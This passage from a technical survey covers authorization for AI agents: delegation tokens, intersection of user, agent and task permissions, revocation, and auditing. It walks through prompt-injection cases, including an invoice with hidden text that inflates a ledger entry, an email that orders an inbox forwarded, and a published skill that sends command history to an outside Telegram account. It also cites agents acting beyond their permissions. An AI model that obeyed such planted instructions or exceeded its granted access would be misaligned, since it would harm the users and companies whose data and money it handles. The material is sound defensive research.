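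The July version treats an agent as a running program with its own identifier and short-lived credentials. When Alice delegates to the agent, she approves the request in her browser, and the agent separately proves its identity to the authorization server. The access token contains Alice's identifier in the "sub" field and the agent's in the "client_id" field. The resource must use both identifiers in its access decision. It can use them to look up U and A, but the draft leaves the rule for combining U and A to local policy.

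The draft bars the language model from access to any credentials, so a hidden instruction can't make the model reveal them. It also requires the authorization server to turn the user's confirmation into an actual grant, rather than relying on a click on "approve" in the agent's own window. The server might do this after sending a request to her phone, for example, though Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the existing protocol for such requests isn't well suited to confirmations in the middle of a task.

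Inside a tool server, one request may pass through many small services. An attacker who finds an access token in a service's logs could use it to start a new, larger payment. The draft recommends exchanging the access token for a transaction token, which is tied to one transaction and its details, so a token issued for a payment of 400 can't authorize a payment of 4,000.

Other drafts address identity problems that AIMS leaves open. McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards have no consistent way to represent an agent that acts for someone. The draft distinguishes the application registered with the authorization server, the person who authorizes the action and the actor that carries it out. The distinction matters if a company runs hundreds of agents through one registered application, because they would all share the same "client_id". Carleton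 (2026) adapts AIMS to platforms that run agents this way in *Workload Authorization Grant*. Each agent has its own identifier, which the platform never reassigns, but the platform doesn't have to register every new agent with the authorization server.

### Chains of agents

An agent may pass part of its work to another agent. If the agent can pass on only the rights it has for this user, the rule for a chain follows from the rule for one agent. The agent with ceiling A1 has U ∩ A1. It delegates to an agent with ceiling A2, which can use only the part of those rights that its own ceiling includes, (U ∩ A1) ∩ A2. Repeating this for n agents gives:

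**effective = U ∩ A1 ∩ A2 ∩ … ∩ An**

In Red Hat's demonstration, Bob (Finance and Admin) can delegate to the summarizer (Finance and Engineering), which can pass work to a reviewing agent (Engineering and Admin).

| Who makes the request | Departments left | Documents they can open |
|---|---|---|
| Bob alone | Finance, Admin | Financial report, admin policies, public summary |
| Bob through the summarizer | Finance | Financial report, public summary |
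| Bob through the reviewer | Admin | Admin policies, public summary |
| Bob through the summarizer, then the reviewer | None | Public summary |

Every pair in the longest chain shares a department, but no department is common to all three. If the system checked only Bob and the reviewer, the summarizer could use the reviewer to open the admin policies, which the summarizer's own ceiling excludes.

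This could happen if a resource followed RFC 8693 and looked up permissions only for the subject and the current actor. Red Hat instead evaluates every actor in the token. The two approaches can give the same result if the authorization server narrows the scope at each exchange. The summarizer's token would then cover only Finance, so the reviewer's token would not include any restricted department.

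Red Hat also orders the names in its sample tokens differently, with the latest agent in the "sub" field and the user in the innermost "act" field. Its own policy engine expects this order, but a service that follows Jones and colleagues would treat the agent as the person being represented. In a chain of two agents, it would also treat the user as an earlier actor and ignore the user's rights.

The chain rule is safe but can be impractical, because a coordinating agent that only hands out work still needs every permission its specialists use. If the company raises the coordinator's ceiling to cover those permissions, an attacker who takes over the coordinator gains more. The alternative is to let a specialist use some authority of its own, which requires an exception to the intersection.

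### Earlier versions of the chain rule

This problem arose in programming languages decades before it arose with agents. When Java code tried to do something sensitive, such as opening a file, Java's stack inspection checked that code and every direct or indirect caller still waiting for it to finish. All of them needed the permission, so the effective permissions were the intersection of the permissions along the chain of callers.

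Java also allowed an explicit exception to the ordinary permission check, called doPrivileged. Suppose a downloaded program asks a trusted library to display text, and the library has to open a font file. The ordinary check would fail because the program isn't allowed to open files. If the library marks the operation as privileged, the check stops at the library and ignores the code that called it, though the library still needs the permission itself. This works well if the library chooses the font file, but if the program can supply any file name, the library becomes a confused deputy like the compiler at Tymshare.

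Stack inspection also ignores code that has already finished. In *Access Control Based on Execution History* (2003), Abadi and Fournet give the example of a trusted program that asks an untrusted plug-in for the name of a temporary file to delete. The plug-in returns the name of a password file. When the trusted program deletes that file, the plug-in is no longer in the chain of callers, so the check passes.

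Abadi and Fournet propose intersecting the rights of all the code that has run so far, including code that has finished. Once the plug-in has run, the program loses the right to delete the password file. Trusted code can get its rights back by explicitly accepting responsibility for the plug-in's result, ideally after checking it.

The chain formula for agents has the same gap as stack inspection. Suppose the invoice agent asks a research agent to find a supplier's bank details on the web. The research agent returns an attacker's account number and stops. When the invoice agent records the number, the chain contains only Alice and the invoice agent, so the research agent's lower ceiling has no effect. A history-based rule would block this write. Like full provenance tracking, it would also block harmless writes unless a person or a trusted program accepted the result.

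### Tokens that recipients can only narrow

In token exchange, an agent has to contact the authorization server each time it gives another agent a narrower token. Attenuating tokens let the agent make the narrower token itself. Attenuation means narrowing authority when passing it on, so the recipient can't have more than the giver.

Macaroons are a well-known token format of this kind. They use a message authentication code (MAC), a value that someone can calculate from a key and a message but can't work backwards. The service that protects the resource keeps a secret key, K, and creates the first value. Each holder can then add a restriction:

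**t0 = MAC(K, token identifier)**

**t1 = MAC(t0, "ledger only")**

**t2 = MAC(t1, "expires at 10:00")**

The invoice agent might have t1 and give a sub-agent t2 with the list of restrictions. The sub-agent can add another restriction by using t2 as a key, but it can't remove the expiry time, because that would require t1, which it can't recover from t2. The service has K, so it can repeat the calculation to confirm that nobody has changed the list. It then checks that the request meets every restriction.

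Wei and Xiong prove a general version of this guarantee. In their model, each delegation can only remove permissions and add conditions. The permissions at each step are therefore a subset of those at the step before, so no step can exceed the original grant. The proof assumes that the tokens carry the actual permissions, not just a broad scope name, and that an enforcement point evaluates them on every call.

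Attenuation prevents a sub-agent from receiving more authority than its parent has, but it doesn't compute the chain's intersection. If the invoice agent passes on its token without adding a restriction, the sub-agent gets U ∩ A1, even if its own ceiling, A2, is much lower. A2 still has to be added as a restriction or checked at the resource. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that choose the scope by matching it to the meaning of the task. If a model makes that choice, it may give the sub-agent too much of the parent's authority, but no more than the parent has.

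Checking a chain seems to take little time. Wei and Xiong cite a technical report on cA2A, a system that adds attenuating credentials to the Agent-to-Agent protocol, in which verification took about 0.22 milliseconds for each agent in the chain. The report also describes tests of attenuation on 5,400 generated delegation chains. The system rejected attempts to reuse credentials or join pieces of separate chains.

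### Stale tokens and revocation

A token records decisions made when the authorization server issued it. Jones and colleagues describe token exchange as a one-time event that creates no close link between the old token and the new one. An operator may revoke the new token when the old one becomes invalid, but this isn't a general feature of the standard.

Exchanges can therefore prolong an agent's access after the user has lost the underlying right. Suppose the invoice agent gets a one-hour token at 9:00, and an administrator removes Alice's right to write to the ledger at 9:05. At 9:59, the agent exchanges its token for a new one-hour token for a sub-agent. At 10:58, the sub-agent does the same for a second sub-agent. The last token works until 11:58, almost three hours after Alice approved the task. In general, a chain of n tokens that each last for time L can extend access for nearly n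 × L. The authorization server can prevent this by checking Alice's current rights at each exchange, or by never letting a new token outlast the one it replaces.

Revocation is harder when several people have delegated authority to one agent. Suppose Alice and Priya both use a reporting agent, and Alice leaves the company. Shutting down the agent would interrupt Priya's work, but leaving all delegations in place could let the agent continue Alice's work. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that removes individual links from the delegation graph. A shared agent remains accessible as long as at least one independent authorization path is valid.

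The remaining path must not depend on the removed link. If Priya's authority over the agent came only from Alice, it should end when Alice's does. The remaining path should also support only Priya's requests. If the agent uses Priya's authority to finish Alice's report, it becomes a confused deputy, which Ibrahim and Li's design also allows when users share an agent. Each request therefore needs to identify the delegation it uses, and the system should cancel every token that came from Alice's delegation.

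### Spending limits shared by several agents

An intersection can limit what each agent may do without limiting what the agents can do together. Suppose Alice lets the invoice agent spend 2,000 on a task. The agent divides the work among four sub-agents and gives each a token with the same limit. No token exceeds the original, so every delegation passes the attenuation check, but the sub-agents can spend 8,000 between them. If each sub-agent gives the same limit to three more agents, those twelve could spend 24,000.

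Intersecting a limit with itself leaves it unchanged, so combining "at most 2,000" with "at most 2,000" still allows any payment of up to 2,000. The rule contains no information about what the other agents have spent.

The invoice agent could divide the budget, giving each sub-agent 500. The sub-agents then couldn't exceed the total even if they can't communicate, but an invoice for 700 would fail while most of the budget was still unused. A shared record of the remaining budget avoids this problem if each sub-agent reserves money in a single, uninterrupted step before paying.

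Wei and Xiong prove that such reservations preserve a shared limit, provided that no payment can bypass the record and that payments stop when the record is unavailable. When a payment's outcome is unknown, the system should keep the reservation until it learns what happened. If it releases the reservation because no confirmation arrived, but the payment went through, the agents can spend the same money twice. The system should also give each payment a unique identifier so that a retry doesn't create another payment.

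### Fixed tokens and live checks

A resource can check a signed token itself, or it can ask the authorization server about the token on each request, which OAuth calls introspection. Kasselman and colleagues allow both, and also recommend that services subscribe to notices about events such as a disabled account. A service that receives one must stop relying on the affected tokens and stored decisions without undue delay.

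The table compares these methods for an agent that makes 200 calls in 20 minutes. It assumes that the authorization server looks up current rights whenever it issues or checks a token, and that the resource relies entirely on the result.

| Method | How long a removed right can last | Requests to the authorization server | If the authorization server fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | Up to an hour | 1 | The agent continues until the token expires |
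| One-minute tokens | Up to a minute | About 20 | The agent stops within a minute |
| One-hour token with revocation notices | Until the notice takes effect, or up to an hour if it gets lost | 1 | The agent continues, but notices may not arrive |
| Live check on every call | Almost no time | 200 | The agent stops immediately |

Speed is not a strong reason to prefer fixed tokens. At cA2A's reported speed, verifying a chain of three agents on all 200 calls would take about 0.13 seconds. The relationship checks that Ibrahim and Li timed were also fast compared with a language model's planning.

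Availability is a better reason. A server that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If each call needs live answers from three such servers, and they fail independently, the agent is blocked for a little over two hours a month. A company might accept that downtime for payments but not for looking up a delivery date.

The resource can avoid much of this overhead by making the live check itself. The ledger has to be running to accept an entry, so looking up Alice's rights in its own access list adds no dependence on another company's server. The token can supply her identity and the agent's ceiling, which usually changes less often than the task. Then even an agent with a one-hour token can't make the late write five minutes after Alice loses the right. A change to the agent's ceiling could still take up to an hour to take effect, so actions such as large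 payments may justify a live check of the ceiling too.

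## Harmful actions that fall within the intersection

Up-to-date permission checks and narrow tokens do not stop the false entry in Alice's ledger. Suppose the supplier's invoice totals 4,900, but hidden text in it leads the agent to record 9,400. Alice and the agent are both allowed to write to the ledger, so the check passes even though Alice never wanted the entry.

Alice's permission has always let her enter wrong amounts as well as right ones, and the company relied on her judgment to enter the right ones. When the agent makes the entry, the company relies instead on the agent's judgment, which the supplier can influence through the invoice.

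### Prompt injection

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents as one body of text, with no reliable boundary between them. An attacker only has to put a command where the model will read it, such as an email, a web page or an invoice, and doesn't need an account on the company's systems.

Some instructions in documents are legitimate, so ignoring them all isn't a solution. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The list tells the agent to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. One of those emails contains a command to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. Both instructions come from emails, and the agent can obey both, so the user gets the summary and may notice nothing wrong. Shi and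 colleagues also tested three programs trained to detect injected instructions and found that they missed many and raised many false alarms.

Wei and Xiong consider prompt injection an access control problem. In their view, an instruction such as "also copy Bob" in a document is data presented as authority. They argue that a system should decide what role a text may play before the model reads it. An invoice could then supply an amount but could not change what the agent may do. This would help if an invoice contained an instruction to email someone, but it helps less with the false entry, because the attacker wants to change the amount itself.

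The intersection rule limits the damage an injected instruction can do, though less so when the user and agent share more permissions. If the invoice contained an instruction to read payroll, approve a payment or email a contract to a competitor, the request would fail, because Alice and the agent share only the permissions to read and write to the ledger. But an attacker could still use those permissions to corrupt every supplier's balance.

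### A skill that sent data to an outsider

The harmful instruction can also come from software the user installed on purpose. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that teach an agent to do a particular job. They found a published skill called "deep-work", whose stated purpose is to track periods of concentrated work and chart them on the user's own computer.

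A user might ask for a chart of the last seven days. The agent only needs to read the local records and draw the chart. But the skill also instructs the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account, and to collect the computer's identifiers, network settings and command history to send out.

The user is allowed to read their own command history and send messages, and an agent with general access to the computer can do both. The intersection rule would therefore allow the agent to send the command history in a message.

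A company can't always prevent these harmful actions by reducing the agent's maximum permissions, because the same action may be right for one task and wrong for another. Wu and colleagues describe a skill that analyzes code and sends a report to an outside address. One user requested this, but another asked only for a summary on their own machine.

### Adding a task limit

The usual proposal is to add a third set, the task limit T, which contains only the permissions that the present task needs:

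**effective = U ∩ A ∩ T**

Like the agent's ceiling, T grants no permissions, but it changes with each request. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that caps an agent's payments at 500. If a user tells the agent to pay 100, the cap in A would still let it pay 499, so the limit of 100 belongs in T.

Whether T stops the false entry depends on how detailed it is:

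| Task limit | An entry of 9,400 for the invoice of 4,900 |
|---|---|
| The agent may write to the ledger | Allowed |
| The agent may write entries for this supplier | Allowed |
| The agent may write entries of up to 10,000 | Allowed |
| The amount must equal the total on the invoice | Blocked |
| The amount must match the company's purchase order | Blocked |

A dishonest supplier could get around the fourth limit by printing 9,400 as the total. The last limit would still work if the purchase order were correct. With that limit added, T includes a check that many accounts departments already make on invoices, with or without agents.

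*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes how a system can apply least privilege by limiting which tools the agent sees, which tools it can use at the current step, which values a call may contain, how much data a tool returns to the model, and what a sub-agent receives. The false entry uses the right tool at the right step, so only the limit on values can stop it.

### Fixed rules

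An administrator can write T in advance for each type of task. *Bounded Agents* (2026) defines a scope as sets of resources, action types and data classifications, plus a list of forbidden combinations of actions. When the system combines two scopes, it intersects the corresponding sets and takes the union of the lists, so restrictions can only accumulate. For example, a scope might allow an agent to read payroll or to email outsiders but not to do both in one session, a rule that neither permission could express on its own.

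These rules depend on how the administrator classifies actions. If "write" covers both saving a draft and changing the ledger, a rule can't ban one without banning the other.

Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes something close to U ∩ A ∩ T, with a ceiling for each role, a program that classifies the current task, and a list of forbidden combinations. Noyan argues that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however it reasons.

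Fixed rules suit invoice processing, where the agent repeats the same task hundreds of times and a person can review the rules once. They are less practical for a general assistant, because nobody can write rules for every request it might get.

### Choosing permissions from a plan

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, derive T from the agent's plan. Their system works as follows:

1. The agent submits a list of the calls it intends to make.
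2. MiniScope looks up which OAuth scopes would allow each call.
3. It selects the cheapest set of scopes that covers the whole plan.
4. If the set includes new scopes, the user can allow them once, for the session or permanently, or refuse.
5. MiniScope checks every call against the approved scopes. It holds the user's credentials, so the agent never sees them.

The third step is an optimization problem. Let x(s) be 1 if MiniScope selects scope s and 0 if it doesn't:

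**minimize the sum of cost(s) × x(s), so that at least one selected scope allows each call**

The weight of a scope is the number of operations it allows. A calculation is necessary because services often offer several ways to authorize one operation. Google Calendar does this for 24 of the 37 operations.

Counting operations is a crude measure of risk. A scope that allows only deleting emails would be rated less risky than one that allows five ways of reading them. The count also ignores how much data each operation can reach. In Google Calendar, MiniScope ranks a scope for reading public events as riskier than one for reading events in general, because the first allows more operations. Zhu and colleagues note that developers can substitute a different measure.

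*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best answer is unique. Suppose a task could use either a scope that exposes the user's contacts or one that exposes the calendar. Neither scope contains the other, so least privilege doesn't determine which is smaller, and the choice depends on the measure used to compare them.

The plan comes from the agent, so injected text can change it. Zhu and colleagues give the example of an email containing an invitation to a film night and an instruction for the agent to delete the message after replying. The agent then requests permission to delete emails as well as send them, so the user has a chance to notice. But MiniScope doesn't protect against attacks that stay within scopes the user has already approved. It would let the false entry through, because the real task also requires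 writing to the ledger.

Wei and Xiong add that even the smallest set of permissions a plan needs can be too large, for example when an agent plans to use a hosted service for records it could have processed locally.

### Writing a policy for each task

Shi and colleagues' system, Progent, has a language model write rules about which tools the agent may call and with what values. For the to-do list, the first rules allow only a search for the email the user mentioned. After the agent reads the list, the model proposes adding permission to read recent emails and post to Slack. Once the agent finds the user's Slack name, the model limits the Slack permission to that recipient.

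A separate program then compares the old and new policies mathematically to determine whether the new one allows any call that the old one didn't. If not, the update takes effect automatically. If it does, someone has to approve it. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink or stay the same:

**allowed(P1) ⊇ allowed(P2) ⊇ allowed(P3) …**

The symbol ⊇ means that the left set contains everything in the right set. If the hidden command causes the model to propose permission to forward the inbox, the comparison shows that this is an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

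*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a stricter approach for coding agents. The system sets the ceiling for the whole task before the agent reads any files or tool results, so instructions hidden in them can't affect the ceiling. But the ceiling also can't account for anything the agent discovers later. In the to-do list example, the user's request alone doesn't reveal that the agent will need Slack.

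### Matching permissions to the meaning of a task

Some systems use a model to judge whether a permission fits the request. Zhou and Zhang cite work by El Helou and colleagues, who issue tokens with scopes chosen by how closely they match the task in meaning. In *MasDrift* (2026), a model compares each call with the authorized scope and returns "match", "mismatch" or "uncertain". If the model fails to answer, the system records the result as uncertain and doesn't treat it as permission.

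PAuth, a system by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, is more exact. Each service translates the user's request into a formula for the call it should receive. If a user asks to pay a quarter of a Citibank balance from a Chase account, Chase's formula requires a payment to Citibank equal to the balance divided by four. Citibank signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is 400, Chase accepts a payment of 100 and refuses 101. An ordinary scope couldn't contain this limit, because nobody knew the balance when the user made the request.

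PAuth could stop the false entry if the ledger required the total to come from a trusted invoice system. It would still accept an inflated total from that system, because it assumes that the data each service is responsible for is correct.

### Tests of Progent, PAuth and MiniScope

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with injected instructions. They used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, both as the agent and to write the policies. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defense and 1.0% with Progent, even though the test automatically approved every expansion of the policies. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining successful attacks on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

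Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent toward a different but legitimate hotel. They say that Progent can't stop attacks that use only the privileges the task needs. The exclusion is reasonable for a test of Progent, but the 1.0% figure therefore leaves out attacks much like the false entry.

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 ordinary tasks and 634 harmful calls, which changed a value, used a different tool or skipped a condition such as a budget limit. PAuth accepted all 100 tasks and blocked all 634 calls. This result depends on users submitting unambiguous requests that they have reviewed carefully. Every service must also run a language model that translates the requests correctly, which would be difficult for an old accounting system.

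To measure wrong grants, Zhu and colleagues gave five language models MiniScope's job of choosing scopes for a plan. The requests were artificial but involved ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. The three commercial models matched MiniScope's answer 70–83% of the time, and the two open models 20–34%. In tasks that used several applications, GPT-5's choices allowed 12% more operations than MiniScope's, and those of Qwen3-30B, an open model, allowed 119% more. These are 2025 models, so newer ones may do better. The comparison treats MiniScope's answer as correct, so it can't reveal MiniScope's own mistakes. Zhu and colleagues also didn't test MiniScope against attacks or measure how many tasks agents failed to finish with it.

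Zhu and colleagues also examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services and found six that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra scopes allowed it to change and delete emails, although ChatGPT described the connector as read-only.

### Counting what a defense would have allowed

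If an attack fails because the agent ignored the injected instruction, the test doesn't show whether the defense would have blocked the attack. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures this directly by testing a defense on calls that the agent never made.

In one AgentDojo task, the agent must read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent by changing the amount of scheduled payment 7 to 1,200. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the notice to redirect payment 6, a Spotify subscription, to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool, so a defense that checks only tool names must allow both or neither.

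Ajar works through the benchmark's own solution to each task. At each step, it offers the defense several possible next calls and records which ones it would allow. Some are necessary for the task. Others use an unnecessary tool, put the wrong values in a necessary one, or carry out one of the benchmark's attacks. Each unnecessary call has a weight, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or other people. The main score is:

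**leakage = weight of the unnecessary calls allowed ÷ weight of all the unnecessary calls offered**

A defense could get a perfect score of 0 by refusing everything, so Ajar also measures the share of necessary calls that it allows.

Sharma, Lin and colleagues generated 10,471 tests from 97 tasks and ran them against five defenses. Progent and AC4A enforce policies that a model writes. Permission Assistant has a model predict whether the user would approve each call. CaMeL tracks where data came from and restricts where it can go. Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, lets a model approve actions instead of asking the user. In the table, Claude Sonnet 5 makes the decisions or writes the policies for all five. The first and last rows are reference points, with the tools or exact calls each task needs taken from the benchmark's answers.

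| Defense | Leakage | Attacks it would allow | Necessary calls allowed | Tasks finished without and with the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of tool names | 0.355 | 99 of 609 | 100% | Not applicable |
| Auto mode | 0.301 | 74 of 581 | Not measured | 92.4% and 89.0% |
| AC4A | 0.111 | 46 of 609 | 71.5% | 85.6% and 50.5% |
| Progent | 0.103 | 34 of 609 | 90.2% | 87.6% and 87.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.090 | 16 of 609 | 70.0% | 86.6% and 64.9% |
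| Permission Assistant | 0.081 | 25 of 609 | 96.1% | 85.6% and 74.2% |
| List of exact calls | 0.002 | 1 of 609 | 91% | Not applicable |

The list of tool names would stop 510 of the 609 attacks, because those need a tool that the task doesn't. The other 99 misuse the task's own tools, as the false entry does. Limiting a task by tool name alone is therefore well worth doing, but it doesn't stop the kind of attack this section is mainly about.

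Progent and AC4A have almost the same leakage, but agents finished 87.6% of tasks with Progent and only 50.5% with AC4A. A defense can therefore reach a given level of protection without giving up useful work. Task completion fell by 5.2 percentage points when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote Progent's policies. With either model writing the policies, Progent also refused more than a fifth of the calls that were permitted for a task but not needed to finish it.

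When Sharma, Lin and colleagues stopped Progent from updating its policies, its leakage rose from 0.103 to 0.161. The updates removed more excess permission than they added, which supports Shi and colleagues' decision to let the policy change during a task.

Small differences in the table mean little because the uncertainty ranges for AC4A, Progent, CaMeL and Permission Assistant all overlap. The benchmark confirms only 27% of the labels that mark a call as necessary or not, and the rest depend on Ajar's rules for constructing the tests. Auto mode may be at a disadvantage because Anthropic built it for a coding tool, and these tasks involve banking, travel and office work.

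### Excess permissions in published skills and configurations

Wu and colleagues collected 110,046 skills from public marketplaces. After they removed duplicates and unavailable packages, 68,312 remained. SkillScope flagged 8,328 of these as suspicious and confirmed 6,590, or 9.6% of the remaining skills, as over-privileged. To confirm a case, it generates requests that a user might make and checks whether each one authorizes the suspicious action. It also removes the action and reruns the task. If the user still gets what they asked for, the action was unnecessary.

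SkillScope achieved an F1 score of 94.5% on 200 hand-labeled skills. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that are real problems, with recall, the share of real problems that the tool flags. But half of those 200 skills were over-privileged, a much higher share than in the marketplaces, so false alarms probably make up a larger share of the 6,590 than of the skills it flagged in the test.

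*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an auditor can find an agent's excess permissions from its configuration alone, before it runs. It used 1,187 configurations from six sources. Flagging every permission as excessive gave an F1 score of 0.601, and a set of five rules scored 0.654. These scores imply that about 43% of the permissions were excessive and that about 51% of the rules' flags were correct. The rules missed 9% of the excessive permissions. On the configurations that both assessed, a language model did slightly better than the rules, scoring 0.695 against 0.648.

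The combined scores hide large differences between the sources. In one source, the permission the task needed always came first in the list, so a rule that flagged everything after the first item found all 510 excess permissions with no false alarms. That rule would be useless on a configuration in any other order. Configurations from large tool servers also dominated the combined score. For another source, the researchers labeled a permission as excessive if the agent didn't use it in one recorded run, even though the agent might need it in the next.

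A configuration is weak evidence because it usually shows what an agent could do but not what each task needs. SkillScope provides stronger evidence because it tests actions against particular requests.

### Permissions that describe effects

Wei and Xiong argue that permissions should describe what an action does instead of which tool performs it. Permission to use a "send mail" tool doesn't specify which mail the agent may send or to whom. A tool's developer can also change what it does without changing its name, so a permission granted last month may now cover something different.

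They propose writing T as a set of allowed effects that specify which resources the agent may read, what data it may disclose and to whom, what it may change, and how much it may spend. Each tool would need an effect contract, an idea they credit to Zhou and Zhang, which describes what a call to the tool will do. The enforcement point would use the contract to work out each call's effects before allowing it.

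A limit such as "send nothing outside this computer" would stop the deep-work skill's transfer whether the skill used Telegram, email or a web request. To do the same, a list of forbidden tools would have to include every way of sending data.

Wei and Xiong prove that their checks are sound if the contracts are accurate, but they haven't measured the approach in working systems. Someone would have to write a contract for every tool and update it whenever the tool changed. Tools that can do almost anything, such as a command shell, are especially difficult. An accurate contract for one would list nearly every effect, so the system would have to analyze each command.

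Describing effects also doesn't ensure that an amount is correct. T could allow the agent to "increase what the company owes this supplier by the invoiced amount", which is a better limit than "write to the ledger", but the system would still need a reliable source for that amount.

### Errors in a limit written by a model

Zhu and colleagues object to letting a model write the limits because the model may misunderstand the task or follow an injected instruction. A company would then be using one unreliable model to restrain another. The user review that South and colleagues propose could catch some of these mistakes.

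Because the system intersects T with U and A, a mistake in T can't give the agent a permission that its user or its ceiling lacks. At worst, T allows everything and the agent has U ∩ A, as it would without a task limit. This protection holds only if the system enforces U and A separately. If a company gives the agent a broad credential and relies on the model's policy alone, a mistake in the policy can expose everything the credential covers. The same risk could develop gradually if administrators raised the agent's ceiling because they trusted T to narrow it.

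A model can also give different answers to the same question. Sharma, Lin and colleagues ran AC4A three times on identical tasks, and its leakage ranged from 0.096 to 0.136. Any two runs differed on 7–9% of the calls. An agent might therefore be able to do something one day that it can't do the next, even though the task and everyone's rights are the same.

If T is mistakenly made too narrow, it blocks legitimate work, and people may respond by turning the limit off. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate these systems, and recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented.

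A model-written T is still worth using as an additional restriction. In the safest designs, the model writes explicit rules, ordinary software enforces them, and material the agent reads can't widen them without approval.

### Human approval

A company could instead ask Alice to approve every call. She could then stop the false entry, but checking each call takes time and attention. Of the 100 tasks in the PAuth test, 44 needed at least three calls and 26 needed at least five, often with values that the user never specified. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues argue that people can't realistically check a stream of such requests and so turn on automatic approval.

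Asking users for confirmation less often helps. When Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18–60% of them, depending on how cautious the user was. For a user simulated by a language model, it asked roughly a quarter as often as a system that required permission for each operation. Progent needed approval for only 6% of its policy updates on AgentDojo.

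When a person reviewed Progent's initial policies and expansions, no attacks succeeded. But Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would refuse unrestricted money transfers and recognize an attacker's address. A busy employee may do much worse. Even with automatic approval, only 1.0% of attacks succeeded, so the reviewer had few attacks left to stop.

Approval works best when the reviewer sees information that can expose the mistake. If Alice sees only the prompt "Record 9,400 for this supplier?", she may approve it because the supplier is familiar and the amount is plausible. If she also sees the invoice total of 4,900 and the purchase order, she is much more likely to notice the error. Software could also compare the figures and ask her only when they disagree, leaving her more attention for those few entries.

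The company may later have to show that she approved an entry. A confirmation recorded only in the agent's own log doesn't prove that anyone authorized the action, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) explains.

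## Checking logged actions against granted rights

An auditor working months later has to repeat the enforcement point's decision from records. For each logged action, they check whether Alice and the agent both had the permission when the agent acted.

### The audit procedure

The auditor can take each entry in the log and follow these steps:

1. Identify the user, the agent, the operation, the resource, the arguments and the time. Arguments are the particular values in a call, such as an amount or a recipient.
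2. Reconstruct U and A at that time, by starting with a dated copy of each set and applying every later change up to the moment of the action.
3. Load the version of the policy that applied then, including its deny rules, its limits and its rules for handling errors.
4. Work out separately whether Alice's rights and the agent's ceiling covered the action. Each answer can be yes, no or unknown.
5. Combine the answers into a verdict.

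Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, use three verdicts for a single action: it complies with the policy, violates it, or is undecidable, meaning that the records can't settle the question. For the intersection rule, the answers combine as follows:

| Did Alice's rights cover the action? | Did the agent's ceiling cover it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Complies |
| No | Yes, no or unknown | Violates |
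| Yes, no or unknown | No | Violates |
| Yes | Unknown | Undecidable |
| Unknown | Yes or unknown | Undecidable |

A logged action is a violation if either the user or the agent lacked permission for it, because delegated access is limited to the intersection of their permissions. An auditor can therefore sometimes identify a violation by checking only one party's permissions.

The auditor must also establish in the first step whether the agent was acting for a user. The invoice agent writes to its own processing log, which Alice is not allowed to do. If the records don't distinguish the agent's own duties from its work for her, all those writes look like violations.

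### Alice's four requests as log entries

Suppose the log for December 7, 2026 shows that the agent carried out all four requests described earlier. At 9:05, an administrator removed Alice's right to write to the ledger.

| Time | Logged action | Alice's rights at that time | Agent's ceiling at that time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Read payroll | Covered it | Did not cover it | Violates |
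| 9:01 | Read a supplier's contract | Did not cover it | Covered it | Violates |
| 9:03 | Record 9,400 for an invoice of 4,900 | Covered it | Covered it | Complies |
| 9:10 | Write another ledger entry | Did not cover it | Covered it | Violates |

A working enforcement point would have refused the payroll and contracts requests. If they succeeded according to the log, the agent either bypassed the check or was covered by an exception, such as an AWS resource policy that names its session.

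The false entry passes the audit because the audit applies the same rule as the enforcement point, which also allowed it. The auditor could catch it by checking against a stricter policy, such as a task limit that requires the amount to match the purchase order. The auditor would then need the amount and the purchase order, as well as the record that the agent wrote to the ledger.

To check the late write, the auditor needs a dated history of permission changes that gives Alice's rights at 9:10. A list from another time can mislead them even if it is accurate. The current list shows that Alice can't write to the ledger, which makes every entry the agent ever made for her look like a violation, while a list from the morning of December 7 makes the late write look compliant.

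The auditor also has to compare times from separate systems. If the ledger's clock and the permission system's clock may differ by a minute, the auditor can't tell whether an entry timestamped 30 seconds after the removal was actually made before or after it. If the policy lets the enforcement point reuse a decision for ten minutes, the late write exceeded Alice's rights at the time but complied with the company's policy, so the auditor has to know which of the two they are checking.

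*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, proposes an authorization transition record that contains the previous permissions, the new ones, the event that caused the change and the party responsible. An auditor can replay these records to find the permissions in force at any moment of an agent's run.

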